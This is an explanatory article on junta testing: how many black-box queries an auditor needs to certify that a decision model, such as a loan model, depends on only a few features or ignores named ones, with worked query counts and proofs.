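# What queries can prove about how few features a model's decisions depend on

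## What does it mean to certify that a model depends on only a few features?

Lenders, insurers and public agencies use computer models that turn a list of facts about a person, called features, into a decision. A model may take in a thousand features and still base its decisions on only a handful, and sometimes its owner claims that it does. An auditor checking such a claim often cannot see the model's code or internal numbers, and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Junta testing, a topic in theoretical computer science, concerns how many inputs the auditor needs to submit and what the outputs then establish. A function is called a junta, after the political term for a small ruling group, if a few of its features determine its value.

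### The model as a function

A model can be treated as a function f that takes n features and returns one output. In the simplest case, each feature and the output are either yes or no, written 1 or 0. For example, a loan model might take n = 1,000 such features, including "owns a home" and "missed a payment last year", and return approve or deny. An input is one setting of all 1,000 features, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰¹. The lender states that at most k = 5 of the features matter, and the auditor will tolerate a discrepancy on up to a share ε = 1% of inputs. A query consists of an input the auditor chooses and the model's output on it.

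A feature is relevant if changing it alone changes the output for at least one input. Blum's *Open problem* gives an example. In loan terms, the rule approves an applicant if feature 1 is yes and feature 2 is no, or 2 is yes and 5 is no, or 5 is yes and 1 is no. It therefore approves unless all three answers are the same. Only these three features are relevant, however many other questions are on the application form.

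A k-junta is a function with at most k relevant features. *Testing Juntas*, an encyclopedia entry by Blais, instead defines it as a function for which there is a set J of at most k features such that any two inputs that agree on J get the same output. The two definitions are equivalent. If J contains all the relevant features and two inputs agree on J, we can change the first input into the second one feature at a time, and the output never changes because every feature we change is irrelevant. Conversely, if any two inputs that agree on J get the same output, a feature outside J can never change the output by itself, so every relevant feature is in J. The lender's statement means that some rule on some set of five features reproduces the model, but it does not identify the rule or the features. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to pick five features from 1,000, and 2³², or about 4.3 billion,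 possible rules on any five.

Yes/no features keep the explanation simple, but the definition also applies to features with any finite number of values, and *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* (2026) uses it for real numbers. The number of relevant features does depend on how the data is encoded. If the lender stores an income band as ten separate yes/no flags, a model that uses only income may have ten relevant features.

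### Why exact certification is out of reach

Suppose the model follows a five-feature rule everywhere except at one input z, where it gives the opposite decision. Changing any one of the other 995 features at z doesn't affect the rule's output, but the model follows the rule at the new input, so its decision changes and that feature is relevant. A single exception among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs therefore turns a 5-junta into a function with 1,000 relevant features.

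An auditor has no practical way to find z. If its position is random, a trillion queries have a probability of roughly 10⁻²⁸⁹ of hitting it. Choosing queries cleverly does not help, because until one hits z, every output matches the simple rule and shows only that z is elsewhere. Ron and Tsur (2011), in *On Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Function*, use the simplest version of this example, a function that is 0 on all inputs but one, to show that counting relevant features exactly can take a number of queries exponential in n. A rough count can take as many queries, because the function has n relevant features but is hard to distinguish from a constant function, which has none.

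Two queries can prove that a feature is relevant if they differ only in that feature and get different outputs. Twelve queries can therefore prove that a model is not a 5-junta, by showing that six features are relevant. But proving that it is a 5-junta would require querying every input, since a single unseen input could be the exception. For particular classes of functions, *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (2026) defines a procedure that returns a small set of features with a witness to the relevance of each one. For the remaining features, the procedure establishes only that ignoring them gives a function close to f.

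### Distance

Any feasible guarantee must therefore allow for exceptions on some share of inputs. The distance between two functions is the share of inputs on which their outputs differ. For now, every input counts equally, as if the auditor answered each question on the application form by tossing a coin, even though this produces some unrealistic applicants. A function is ε-close to the k-juntas if its distance from some k-junta is at most ε, and ε-far if its distance from every k-junta is more than ε.

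A model with more relevant features can be closer to a 5-junta than a model with fewer. A model that approves only when six particular features are all yes has six relevant features and approves 1 input in 64. Every 5-junta errs on at least that share of inputs, and denying everyone errs on exactly that share, so the model is at distance 1.56% and is ε-far at the 1% tolerance. If the model also requires a seventh feature, it approves only 1 input in 128. Denying everyone then errs on 0.78% of inputs, so this model is ε-close. If instead the output depends on whether the number of yeses among six features is odd or even, the distance from every 5-junta is 50%, because any five-feature rule ignores at least one of the six, and changing that feature always reverses the model's output.

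When all inputs count equally, at most one 5-junta can be within 1% of the loan model. Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, note that under this weighting two different k-juntas disagree on at least 2⁻ᵏ of inputs, which is 3.1% for k = 5. Two 5-juntas that were both within 1% of the loan model would disagree on at most 2% of inputs, which is below that minimum. With a looser tolerance or a different weighting of the inputs, the model might be close to several 5-juntas that use different features.

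### What a tester does

A tester for k-juntas is a randomised procedure that queries a function f and then accepts or rejects. It must accept with probability at least 2/3 if f is a k-junta, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if f is ε-far from every k-junta. If f is not a k-junta but is ε-close to one, the tester is, in Blais's words, "free to output anything". Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, calls this approximate decision. Allowing either answer in these intermediate cases is what lets the tester use few queries. The probabilities come from the tester's own random choices, so the guarantees hold for each function, however contrived, provided that it stays fixed while the auditor queries it.

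In the simplest case, k = 0, a model is a 0-junta if it ignores all its features, so it approves everyone or denies everyone. The tester queries m random inputs and accepts if all the outputs agree, so it always accepts a constant model. If the model is more than 1% away from both constants, it approves more than 1% of inputs and denies more than 1%, so all m outputs agree with probability at most 0.99ᵐ + 0.01ᵐ. With m = 110 this is just under 1/3, as the definition requires, however many features the model has.

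This tester has one-sided error, meaning that it never rejects a function that has the property. A tester with two-sided error may wrongly accept or wrongly reject. Every rejection by a one-sided tester comes with proof. Suppose the tester rejected after receiving outputs that some k-junta could also have produced. Run on that k-junta with the same random choices, it would make the same queries, receive the same outputs and reject, but a one-sided tester never rejects a k-junta. So no k-junta can produce the outputs that led to the rejection, and the auditor can give them to a third party as proof. A two-sided tester can instead rely on strong evidence, as Beretta and colleagues put it.

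For some properties, proof takes far more queries than evidence. To test whether a model approves more than half of all inputs, a random sample of size proportional to 1/ε² gives a good two-sided answer. One of Goldreich's exercises shows that a one-sided tester would have to query about half of all inputs, because until then the model might approve every unseen input. Junta testing, however, has efficient one-sided testers.

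Testers can also be adaptive, choosing each query based on earlier outputs, or non-adaptive, fixing all queries in advance so that the auditor can submit them as a single batch. Anyone can make an adaptive tester non-adaptive by listing the queries it would make for every possible sequence of outputs, but the number of queries grows exponentially. Twelve adaptive queries with yes/no outputs become as many as 4,095 non-adaptive ones.

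### Lowering the error by repetition

An error probability of 1/3 is too high for a certificate, but that figure is only a convention, and repeating the test reduces it quickly. With a one-sided tester, the auditor runs the test several times with fresh random choices and rejects the model if any run rejects it. An ε-far model passes one run with probability at most 1/3, so it passes all five of five runs with probability at most 1/243, or 0.4%, and all thirteen of thirteen with probability below one in a million. With a two-sided tester, a single rejection may be a mistake, so the auditor takes the majority result. This requires more runs. If each run is right with probability exactly 2/3, it takes 47 runs to bring the majority's error below 1%.

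In both cases the error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, so published bounds often include a factor of log(1/δ), where δ is the probability of accepting an ε-far function. For example, a one-sided adaptive tester for k-juntas needs on the order of (k/ε + k log k) · log(1/δ) queries, according to a 2009 theorem by Blais as restated in *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026).

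Repeating the test does not change the tolerance ε. An auditor who wants to overlook only 0.1% of inputs needs a test designed for 0.1%, which takes about ten times as many queries per run in the k = 0 example. Repetition also raises the chance of rejecting a model that is ε-close to a 5-junta without being one. If a one-sided tester rejects such a model 10% of the time, the model fails at least one of five runs 41% of the time.

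### Reading the verdict

Suppose the auditor has brought the test's error probability down to 1% and the loan model passes. The auditor may then write that if the model had been more than 1% away from every 5-junta, the test would have rejected it with probability at least 99%. This does not prove that the model is a 5-junta, because the model with one exceptional input passes almost every time, and a model that departs from its five-feature rule on half a percent of inputs might also pass, whatever those inputs are.

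The probability that a passing model is a 5-junta, or close to one, depends on which models the auditor tests, so a tester with 1% error does not by itself make that probability 99%. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 models are 5-juntas and the other 500 are ε-far. A one-sided tester with 1% error passes all of the 5-juntas and about five of the others, so roughly 1% of the models that pass are ε-far. If only 10 of the 1,000 are 5-juntas and 990 are ε-far, the same tester passes those 10 and about 10 of the others, so about half of the models that pass are ε-far. To calculate the probability, the auditor needs a prior estimate of how common sparse models are, which the queries do not supply.

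Rejection by a one-sided tester is more conclusive, since it proves that at least six features are relevant. But it does not prove that the model is ε-far from every five-feature rule, because the sixth feature may matter only on a tiny share of inputs that the tester happened to query. An auditor therefore can't use the rejection alone to report that the model is more than 1% away from any five-feature rule.

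### Where the question came from

The question grew out of learning theory. In the early 1990s, Avrim Blum and others studied how a program can learn a rule when most of the attributes it sees are irrelevant to that rule. *The Junta Problem* (2009), a blog essay, recalls that researchers knew the problem for years before it got its name, and that Blum says Lisa Hellerstein was also involved at the start. Beretta and colleagues quote Blum's 1994 survey as saying that nearly all results in machine learning deal with separating relevant from irrelevant information. Procedures for learning juntas assumed that the unknown function was a junta. *Testing Juntas* (Blais, 2010), a survey with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, points out that in practice one often does not know this, so it makes sense to test before trying to learn.

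An earlier general method for turning learners into testers gave a junta test whose query count grew with k log n and with 2ᵏ, where n is the total number of features. *Testing juntas* (Fischer, Kindler and colleagues, 2003) removed the dependence on n. Its tests need a number of queries polynomial in k and proportional to 1/ε, so the same bound applies to a loan model with a thousand features and one with a million.

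## How does an auditor check that particular named features are not used?

A lender may make the narrower claim that its model ignores certain named features, such as the applicant's sex and postcode. This is easier to check than the claim that at most five features matter, because the auditor knows which features to vary. Suppose the application form records sex in one yes/no feature and postcode in six more, enough to distinguish 64 districts. The auditor then wants to know whether the model ignores this set S of seven features, however it uses the other 993.

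### The independence test

Blais describes a simple procedure for this, the independence test, which Fischer, Kindler and colleagues built into their junta testers:

1. Draw an input at random, here by tossing a coin for each of the 1,000 features.
2. Copy the input, and in the copy redraw only the features in S.
3. Submit both inputs and compare the outputs.
4. Repeat with new inputs, and reject the claim if the outputs of any pair differ.

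If the model ignores S, the two outputs always agree, so the test has one-sided error. If the outputs differ, the two inputs are a distinguishing pair. This proves that S contains a relevant feature, but it doesn't show whether sex or postcode is responsible. The test is non-adaptive and needs no explanation of the model's decisions.

The influence of S is the probability that the outputs of such a pair differ. For example, suppose half of all inputs satisfy a rule that does not involve S, and the model approves those applicants unless they come from one particular district out of 64. The outputs differ if the applicant satisfies the rule and exactly one of the two inputs has the refused district. The influence is therefore 1/2 × 2 × 1/64 × 63/64, or 1.54%.

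Redrawing sometimes returns the old values. A single yes/no feature keeps its value half the time, so its influence is half the probability that reversing it changes the output. Reversing every feature in S instead of redrawing them, which an auditor might try in order to save queries, can miss a dependence completely. Biswas and Sarkar (2021) give an example in *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function*. In loan terms, the model approves if feature 1 is no, feature 2 is yes, and exactly one of features 3 and 4 is yes. Reversing features 3 and 4 together never changes the output, but redrawing them changes it with probability 1/8.

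### From influence to distance

Here the auditor's 1% tolerance is for the distance to the nearest function that ignores S. That distance is between half the influence of S and all of it.

To see why, fix the 993 other features and let p be the share of settings of S for which the model approves. A function that ignores S must give the same output for all these settings. The best it can do is to follow the majority, and it then differs from the model on a share min(p, 1 − p) of them. In the independence test, the two inputs have independently drawn settings of S, so the model approves one and denies the other with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over the other features gives:

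- distance = average of min(p, 1 − p)
- influence = average of 2p(1 − p)

The product 2p(1 − p) equals the smaller of p and 1 − p multiplied by twice the larger. The larger is between 1/2 and 1, so the product is between one and two times the smaller. Therefore distance ≤ influence ≤ 2 × distance.

The influence and the distance are equal if p is always 0, 1/2 or 1, as when the model approves all women and no men. The influence is nearly twice the distance if only a few settings of S change the decision. For example, in the model that refuses one district, postcode has an influence of 1.54%, but the model's distance from a function that ignores postcode is 1/2 × 1/64, or 0.78%.

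Published thresholds need care because some papers report influence values twice as large as those here. Blais's survey multiplies the probability by two so that influence runs from 0 to 1. *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (Bao, Gao and Yao, 2026) gets the same doubled value by defining influence through Fourier coefficients, the weights in a function's expansion as a sum of parity functions. An influence of 1% here is 2% on the doubled scale. Halving the influence turns that paper's lemma, that influence is at least twice the distance, into the first inequality above. It likewise turns the bound of four times the distance in *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing* (2025) into the second.

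### Ruling out an influence and measuring it

If the influence of S is 1% or more, the probability that the outputs agree in all 300 pairs is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An auditor who sees no change in 300 pairs (600 queries) can therefore rule out an influence of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Since the distance is at most the influence, this also rules out a distance of 1% or more. In general, ln(1/δ)/ε pairs are enough to rule out an influence of ε or more with error probability δ. The number of features in S does not matter, so 600 queries are enough even if S contains half of all the features.

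These 300 pairs have a 99% chance of detecting the model that refuses one district in 64. If there were 1,024 districts and the model refused one of them, the influence would be 0.1%, and the same test would miss it about three times in four. An auditor who suspects a particular district can do much better by submitting each random applicant twice, once with that district and once with another. If the suspicion is right, the outputs differ for half of the applicants, so the chance that ten pairs all agree is below one in a thousand.

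Measuring an influence takes more queries than ruling it out. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of changes observed in m pairs differs from the true share by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mt²). Measuring an influence to within one percentage point at 95% confidence therefore requires 18,445 pairs, or 36,890 queries. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 percentage points increases the number of pairs needed to rule out an influence about tenfold, to 2,995, but increases the number needed to measure it a hundredfold, to 1.84 million.

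The first number grows as 1/ε because a single change refutes the claim that the model ignores S. The auditor only needs enough pairs to make a change likely, and about 3/ε are enough for 95% confidence. To measure an influence, the auditor has to distinguish values such as 30% and 31%, and chance variation in the number of changes obscures the difference. If the true influence is q, the observed share of changes among m pairs has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/m), so reducing this to ε takes about q(1 − q)/ε² pairs. That is of order 1/ε² unless q is small, and only of order 1/ε if q is close to ε. For an influence of 1%, about 380 pairs give a margin of roughly one percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much larger number because it holds for every possible value of q.

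The 1/ε² query count also applies to other audits that estimate a rate. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses random sampling with this many queries as a baseline for estimating the difference between two groups' approval rates. Such a difference does not show that the model uses group membership, since the model may instead use features correlated with membership.

Whether tens of thousands of queries are too many depends on how much time and work each one takes. *CAFÉ* (2025), a black-box test of whether a model has unlearned something, makes between 6,240 and 31,200 queries per target, but a complete audit takes less than a second on a laptop. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) considers cases where each record may require a newly generated input and a person to judge the output. In its protocol for verifying an average, the model's owner performs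 on the order of 1/g² evaluations, where g sets the precision, and the auditor only on the order of 1/g.

### Testing the features together

The number of queries needed does not depend on the size of S, so the auditor can test all the named features at once. Biswas and Sarkar prove that adding features to a set never lowers its influence, so if S has an influence below 1%, so does every feature and every smaller group of features in S.

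A set of features can have a large influence even if each feature in it has a small one. Suppose the auditor names 64 yes/no features about an applicant's past addresses. The model uses six other features to select one of these 64, and approves the applicant if the selected feature is yes. Redrawing one address feature changes the output only if that feature is the selected one and its value changes, so each has an influence of 1/64 × 1/2, or 0.78%. An auditor who tested them separately could correctly certify that each is below 1%. But redrawing all 64 together changes the output half the time, and no function that ignores them predicts the model's decisions better than a coin toss. Biswas and Sarkar also prove that the influence of a set is at most the sum of its members' influences, so 64 features with these individual influences can't have a larger joint influence than they do here.

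An auditor who starts from real applications instead of tossing coins can entirely miss a dependence on redundant features. Suppose the form records whether the applicant lives in a certain district in three places, and the model denies anyone for whom at least two of the three entries are yes. In real applications the three entries agree. If the auditor changes one of them, the other two still determine the decision, so each entry appears irrelevant. If the auditor redraws all three by tossing coins, the decision changes half the time.

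*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) proposes a family of measures that account for such joint effects. According to *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017), these measures replace a set of features in one person's data with values from another person's and record the expected effect on the output. They then assign each feature a share using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a group. In the example with three entries, each would get a third of the joint effect. This method takes a lot of computation because it averages over many sets. An auditor who only needs to know whether a named group matters can test that group directly.

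### The data-minimisation audit

European data-protection law gives auditors a reason to ask the opposite question, whether a model needs all the features it takes in. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. In *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance* (NeurIPS 2021), Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella proposed a way to check this with queries alone.

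The audit replaces a feature with the same constant in every input and records how often the prediction changes. This share, measured on inputs drawn from the data the model receives in use, is the model's instability for that feature and constant. A model satisfies data minimisation at level β if every such replacement changes at least a share β of its predictions. If a model fails at the 1% level, its owner could replace some feature with a constant and change fewer than 1% of predictions.

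A low instability also shows that the model is close to a function that ignores the feature, because filling in the constant turns the model into such a function. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) uses this argument, which holds for any distribution of inputs and for sets of features as well as single ones. A high instability is less informative because it may be due to a poor choice of constant. In the model that refuses one district in 64, with postcode treated as a single feature, placing every applicant in the refused district changes 49% of decisions. Placing everyone in any other district changes only 0.78%, which is exactly the model's distance from the nearest function that ignores postcode. The audit therefore considers every possible constant.

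Because the auditor only sees a sample of inputs, Rastegarpanah and colleagues give a Bayesian guarantee. The auditor starts with a probability distribution for each instability, Beta(1/2, 1/2) in their experiments, and updates it to Beta(1/2 + s, 1/2 + u) after seeing s changed and u unchanged predictions. The auditor then calculates, for each feature and constant, the probability that the instability is below β. The model passes at level β with 95% confidence if these probabilities add up to at most 5%, and fails if any one of them is at least 95%. Otherwise, the auditor makes more queries.

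The starting distribution affects the result. If a model never uses a feature, 191 unchanged predictions with one constant are enough to raise the probability that the instability is below 1% to 95%. Without a prior, ruling out an instability of 1% or more takes 299 unchanged predictions, by the same calculation as for the independence test. Assuming in advance that instabilities near zero are relatively common reduces the number of observations the auditor needs by about a third.

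Trying every constant on every input takes many queries, most of which go to features that clearly matter. Rastegarpanah and colleagues therefore treat each combination of a feature and a constant as an arm in a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Their greedy strategy, for example, always queries the combination most likely to have an instability below β. One version of the audit continues until it can pass or fail the model at a given level. Another makes a fixed number of queries and reports the highest level it can guarantee.

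They tested these methods on three prediction systems:

| System | Data | Model | Features audited | Queries for an exhaustive audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3,823 images of handwritten digits | support vector machine | 9 | 584,000 |
| Census | about 30,000 people, predicting income above $50,000 | decision tree | 5 | 14.2 million |
| Nursery | about 13,000 applicants to Slovenian nursery schools, predicting priority group | decision tree | 8 | 518,000 |

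All three systems satisfied data minimisation at the 1% level, although a few of the repeated runs on Nursery gave the opposite answer. The bandit strategies needed far fewer queries than an even spread across the features. They reached the level guaranteed by the exhaustive audit while using less than 5% as many queries. In a final experiment, the researchers made the Census system require an extra attribute that the model ignored. Every run detected the problem, and the bandit strategies needed about a tenth as many queries as the even spread.

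The audit changes only one feature at a time, and Rastegarpanah and colleagues leave combinations to future work. In the example with three entries for the same district, the audit would find each entry unnecessary, although the lender could not remove all three without changing its decisions. Checking every combination soon becomes infeasible, because nine features have 511 non-empty subsets and each subset has many possible combinations of constants. An auditor who starts with a named set does not have to search through the subsets.

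Later research on data minimisation has mostly aimed to reduce the data that organisations collect or use. *From Principle to Practice* (2023) makes the recorded attributes less detailed, and distinguishes its task from that of the 2021 audit because the audit examines an already trained model. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) cites the audit but treats minimisation as an optimisation problem. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) list the audit among the few works that check existing systems, and find that researchers have no standard way to evaluate minimisation methods.

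Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025) write in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* that it is still unclear how an auditor should verify data minimisation. They train one neural network to edit another so that the second uses fewer inputs while its predictions change as little as possible. The edited network has zero weights on the connections from the inputs it no longer uses, so anyone who can inspect the weights can be certain that it ignores those inputs.

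## How can an auditor check for few relevant features without knowing which they are?

The lender originally claimed that at most five of the 1,000 features matter, but didn't say which five, so the auditor has no particular set to redraw. The auditor could run the independence test on every feature separately, but this takes an enormous number of queries because a model may combine many features that each matter very little. Suppose the model is more than 1% away from every 5-junta. Then the 995 features outside its five most influential have a joint influence above 1%, but this only guarantees that at least one of them has an influence above 1%/995, or about 0.001%. Detecting an influence that small with 95% confidence takes about 476,000 pairs of inputs per feature, or about 950 million queries for all 1,000.

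The adaptive junta test needs at most about 5,800 queries, because it redraws almost all the features at once and searches for a relevant feature only after the output changes. *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally* (Blais, 2009) bases the test on an observation by Avrim Blum, Lisa Hellerstein and Nick Littlestone that a binary search between two inputs with different outputs finds a relevant feature.

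### The test step by step

The auditor keeps a list of the relevant features found so far, which is empty at first.

1. Draw a random input, copy it, and in the copy redraw every feature that is not on the list. Submit both inputs.
2. If the outputs agree, try again with a new pair. After a fixed number of pairs in a row without a change, stop and accept.
3. If the outputs differ, find a relevant feature by binary search and add it to the list.
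4. If the list now has k + 1 features, reject. Otherwise go back to step 1 and start a new stage.

The binary search tests hybrids of the two inputs. Suppose the inputs differ only in features 1 to 8, which are all no in the first input and all yes in the second, and the model denies the first and approves the second. The auditor submits a hybrid with features 1 to 4 from the second input and everything else from the first. If the model denies the hybrid, at least one of features 5 to 8 is relevant, because the hybrid differs from the approved input only in those features. If the model approves the hybrid, at least one of features 1 to 4 is relevant, because the hybrid differs from the denied input only in those. Each query halves the number of candidates, so three queries are enough for eight features and ten for a thousand.

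For example, suppose the model approves if features 3 and 6 are both yes. It denies the hybrid in which features 1 to 4 are yes, approves the one with 1 to 6, and denies the one with 1 to 5. The last two hybrids differ only in feature 6, so feature 6 is relevant. The next stage will probably find feature 3. The auditor now holds feature 6 fixed and redraws the other features, which changes the output in a quarter of the pairs. A search on any of those pairs ends at feature 3. Once both features are held fixed, redrawing the rest never changes the output, so the test accepts.

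Every search finds a new feature, because the two inputs have the same values for all the features already on the list.

### Why a rejection is a proof and an acceptance is not

Each search ends with two inputs that differ in one feature and get different outputs. Once the auditor has found six relevant features, the twelve queries in these pairs prove that the model is not a 5-junta. A 5-junta always passes, so the test has one-sided error. *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing* (2023) points out that junta testers of this kind reject as soon as they find more than k relevant features, however small their influence, which is a drawback if the model is only nearly sparse.

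Suppose the model is more than 1% away from every 5-junta and the list has at most five features. Any function that ignores the unlisted features is a 5-junta, so the model is more than 1% away from it. The influence of the unlisted features is at least as large as the model's distance from the nearest such function, so redrawing them changes the output with probability above 1%, whichever features are on the list. The test accepts such a model only if the two outputs happen to match in every pair over a long run.

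When the test accepts, the features on the list are certainly relevant, but the auditor has only statistical evidence that the others hardly matter. The list also doesn't show how the model combines its features, which takes further queries to learn.

### Counting the queries for the loan model

The test may wrongly stop at any of six stages, with between zero and five features on the list. To keep the total error probability at 5%, the auditor can allow each stage 5%/6, or 1 in 120. By the same formula as for the independence test, this takes ln(120)/0.01 = 478.7 pairs, so the auditor stops after 479 pairs without a change. The maximum cost is:

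- pairs: 6 stages × 479 pairs × 2 queries = 5,748 queries
- searches: 6 finds × 10 queries = 60 queries

The total is 5,808. The sixth search is optional because the pair that leads to it already proves that some feature outside the five on the list is relevant. The search only identifies that feature.

Most audits end well before this maximum. Suppose the model approves anyone with at least three yeses among five particular features. The auditor finds all five within 16 pairs on average. Only the last stage, in which the decision never changes, runs to 479 pairs, so the whole audit takes about 1,040 queries. The earlier model that approves only if six particular features are all yes is 1.56% away from the nearest 5-junta. The auditor finds its six features after an average of 243 pairs, and the test wrongly accepts it less than once in a thousand runs.

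The maximum cost depends mainly on the tolerance:

| Case | Pairs per stage | Maximum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Loan model: 1,000 features, k = 5, 1% tolerance, 95% confidence | 479 | 5,808 |
| A million features | 479 | 5,868 |
| 99.9% confidence | 870 | 10,500 |
| k = 10 | 540 | 11,990 |
| 0.1% tolerance | 4,788 | 57,516 |

If the model had a thousand times as many features, each search would take ten more queries, or 60 more in total. The searches would take as many queries as the pairs only if the model had about 2⁹⁵⁸ features. However, dividing the tolerance by ten multiplies the total number of queries by almost ten.

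The auditor can lower the maximum by setting a single limit on the number of pairs for all the stages together. While the list has fewer than six features, each pair tested on an ε-far model has more than a 1% chance of leading to a new one. The chance of finding fewer than six features with 1,049 pairs is therefore no higher than the chance of fewer than six successes in 1,049 independent trials with a 1% chance each, which is just under 5%. The maximum falls to 2,158 queries, with 2,098 for the pairs and 60 for the searches. But the auditor must then test all 1,049 pairs before accepting any model, so the model with five strong features would take twice as many queries as before.

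When the lender has made no claim, an auditor may still want to know how many features matter. Blais suggests running the test with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it accepts. If the test rejects at 4 and accepts at 8, the model certainly has more than four relevant features and is probably close to an 8-junta.

### Removing the dependence on the number of features

The test described takes on the order of k/ε + k log n queries. The k log n term comes from the searches and is small in practice, but it grows with n. Some growth is unavoidable if the test has to name the features, because singling out one of the 8.25 trillion sets of five features takes at least 43 yes/no outputs. Goldreich (2016) uses this kind of counting in *Lecture Notes on Testing Dictatorships, Juntas, and Monomials* to show that identifying the relevant features is harder than testing how many there are.

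Blais's 2009 refinement lists blocks of features instead of individual features. Before the test starts, the auditor assigns each feature at random to one of s blocks, where s depends on k and ε but not on n. The auditor then redraws all features outside the listed blocks and switches whole blocks at a time to form the hybrids in the binary search. Each search takes log₂ s queries and ends at a block that contains a relevant feature. The test rejects after finding k + 1 such blocks. A k-junta has relevant features in at most k blocks, so it still always passes.

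Grouping the features can hide some of them, however. The earlier model, whose output depends on whether six features contain an odd or even number of yeses, is far from every 5-junta. But if two of the six land in the same block, at most five blocks contain relevant features, and the test accepts. The random-partition lemma shows that this is unlikely if there are enough blocks. In Blais's version, if f is ε-far from every k-junta and the auditor uses s = 10²⁰k⁹/ε⁵ blocks, then with probability at least 5/6 over the choice of partition, redrawing all the other features changes the output with probability at least ε/2, whichever k blocks the auditor leaves unchanged.

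Finding a new block takes at most 2/ε pairs on average, so finding k + 1 of them takes at most 2(k + 1)/ε. By Markov's inequality, the probability of needing more than six times that many is at most 1/6, so 12(k + 1)/ε pairs are enough except with probability at most 1/6. The partition also fails with probability at most 1/6, so the total failure probability is at most the 1/3 that the definition of a tester allows. The searches take another (k + 1) log₂ s queries. The total is O(k log k + k/ε) queries, regardless of the number of features.

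### Why the lemma holds

Blais's original proof splits the function into the joint effects of different groups of features. *Partially Symmetric Functions are Efficiently Isomorphism-Testable* (Blais, Weinstein and Yoshida, 2011) gives a simpler proof that needs only a constant multiple of k² blocks but guarantees a change with probability ε/4 instead of ε/2.

A set of features is a half-core if redrawing all the features outside it changes the output with probability below ε/2, and a quarter-core if that probability is below ε/4. The aim is to show that a union of k blocks is unlikely to be a quarter-core.

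Any two half-cores share more than k features. If the auditor redraws every feature except the shared ones, each redrawn feature lies outside at least one half-core. The influence of a union of two sets is at most the sum of their influences, so the output changes with probability below ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. If the half-cores shared k or fewer features, this probability would be at least ε, because f is ε-far from every k-junta.

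Suppose some half-core has fewer than 2k features. With enough blocks, these features probably all land in different blocks. A union of k blocks then includes at most k of them, too few for the union to be a half-core.

The remaining case is that every half-core has at least 2k features. The common features of two quarter-cores form a half-core, because ε/4 + ε/4 = ε/2, so any two quarter-cores share at least 2k features. Dinur, Safra and Friedgut proved a theorem about families in which any two sets share this many features. It implies that a random set that includes each feature independently with a small probability p is a quarter-core with probability at most p²ᵏ. A union of k out of r blocks is such a set, with p = k/r. There are at most (er/k)ᵏ of these unions, so the probability that any of them is a quarter-core is at most (ek/r)ᵏ, which is tiny if r is a large multiple of k².

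If a model depends strongly on a few features, the partition puts them in different blocks, and if it depends weakly on many, they are spread over more than k blocks.

For k = 5, 216 blocks are enough for the calculation in this proof. A search then takes eight queries instead of ten, which saves at most 12 queries over the whole audit. But the guaranteed probability of a change falls from 1% to 0.25%, so the auditor needs four times as many pairs. Blais's original formula would require about 2 × 10³⁶ blocks for the loan model, so almost certainly every feature would have a block to itself. The auditor of a model with 1,000 features should therefore leave out the blocks. They are useful for proving that the test remains feasible however many features a model has.

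Blais's theorem also covers features and outputs with any finite number of values, and the bound on the number of queries stays the same. The auditor can therefore treat an income band as one feature instead of ten yes/no flags, and the output can be approve, deny or refer to a human. The theorem also holds if the auditor draws each feature's values at their real frequencies instead of tossing a coin, as long as the draws are independent.

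### How few queries could be enough?

The tolerance ε alone requires on the order of 1/ε queries, because until a query hits an approved input, an auditor can't tell a model that denies everyone from one that approves a random set of slightly more than 1% of inputs.

The minimum number of queries also depends on the number of relevant features. Hana Chockler and Dan Gutfreund proved in 2004 that even an adaptive tester needs a number of queries proportional to k. *Adaptivity helps for testing juntas* (Servedio, Tan and Wright, 2015) explains the argument, which compares two kinds of random model. The first kind uses k + 1 features, and a coin toss sets the output for each of their 2ᵏ⁺¹ combinations. Unless k is very small, such a model is almost always far from every k-junta. The second kind ignores one of the k + 1 features, chosen at random, and a coin toss sets the output for each combination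 of the other k, so it is always a k-junta.

To tell the two kinds apart, the auditor must query two inputs that differ only in the ignored feature. The second kind of model always gives these the same output, while the first kind does so only half the time. With either kind, the outputs for any other pair are equally likely to match or differ. The auditor doesn't know which feature to vary, and q queries can include pairs that differ in only one feature for at most q − 1 different features. Suppose we draw a line between the two inputs of one such pair for each feature covered. The lines can't form a closed loop, because returning to the starting input would mean changing each feature back, and each feature has only one line. Without a loop, q points can have at most q − 1 lines between them. With k/6 queries, the auditor therefore has less than a one-in-six chance of having included a pair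 that differs only in the ignored feature, which is too low for a reliable test.

The best test known at the time took on the order of k log k queries at a fixed tolerance, which left a gap of a factor of log k. Beame (2014), in the university lecture *Property Testing of Functions, Junta Testing*, listed this gap as an open question and described a way to attack it through communication. Alice and Bob each hold a set of k + 1 features and want to know whether the sets share one feature or none. They consider the function that records whether the number of yeses is odd or even among the features that belong to exactly one set. If the sets share a feature, this function has 2k relevant features. If not, it has 2k + 2 and is at distance 50% from every 2k-junta, so a junta tester would give them the answer. They can run the tester together by exchanging two bits per query, because each can compute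 their own half of the output. If the problem requires a lot of communication, the tester must therefore make many queries.

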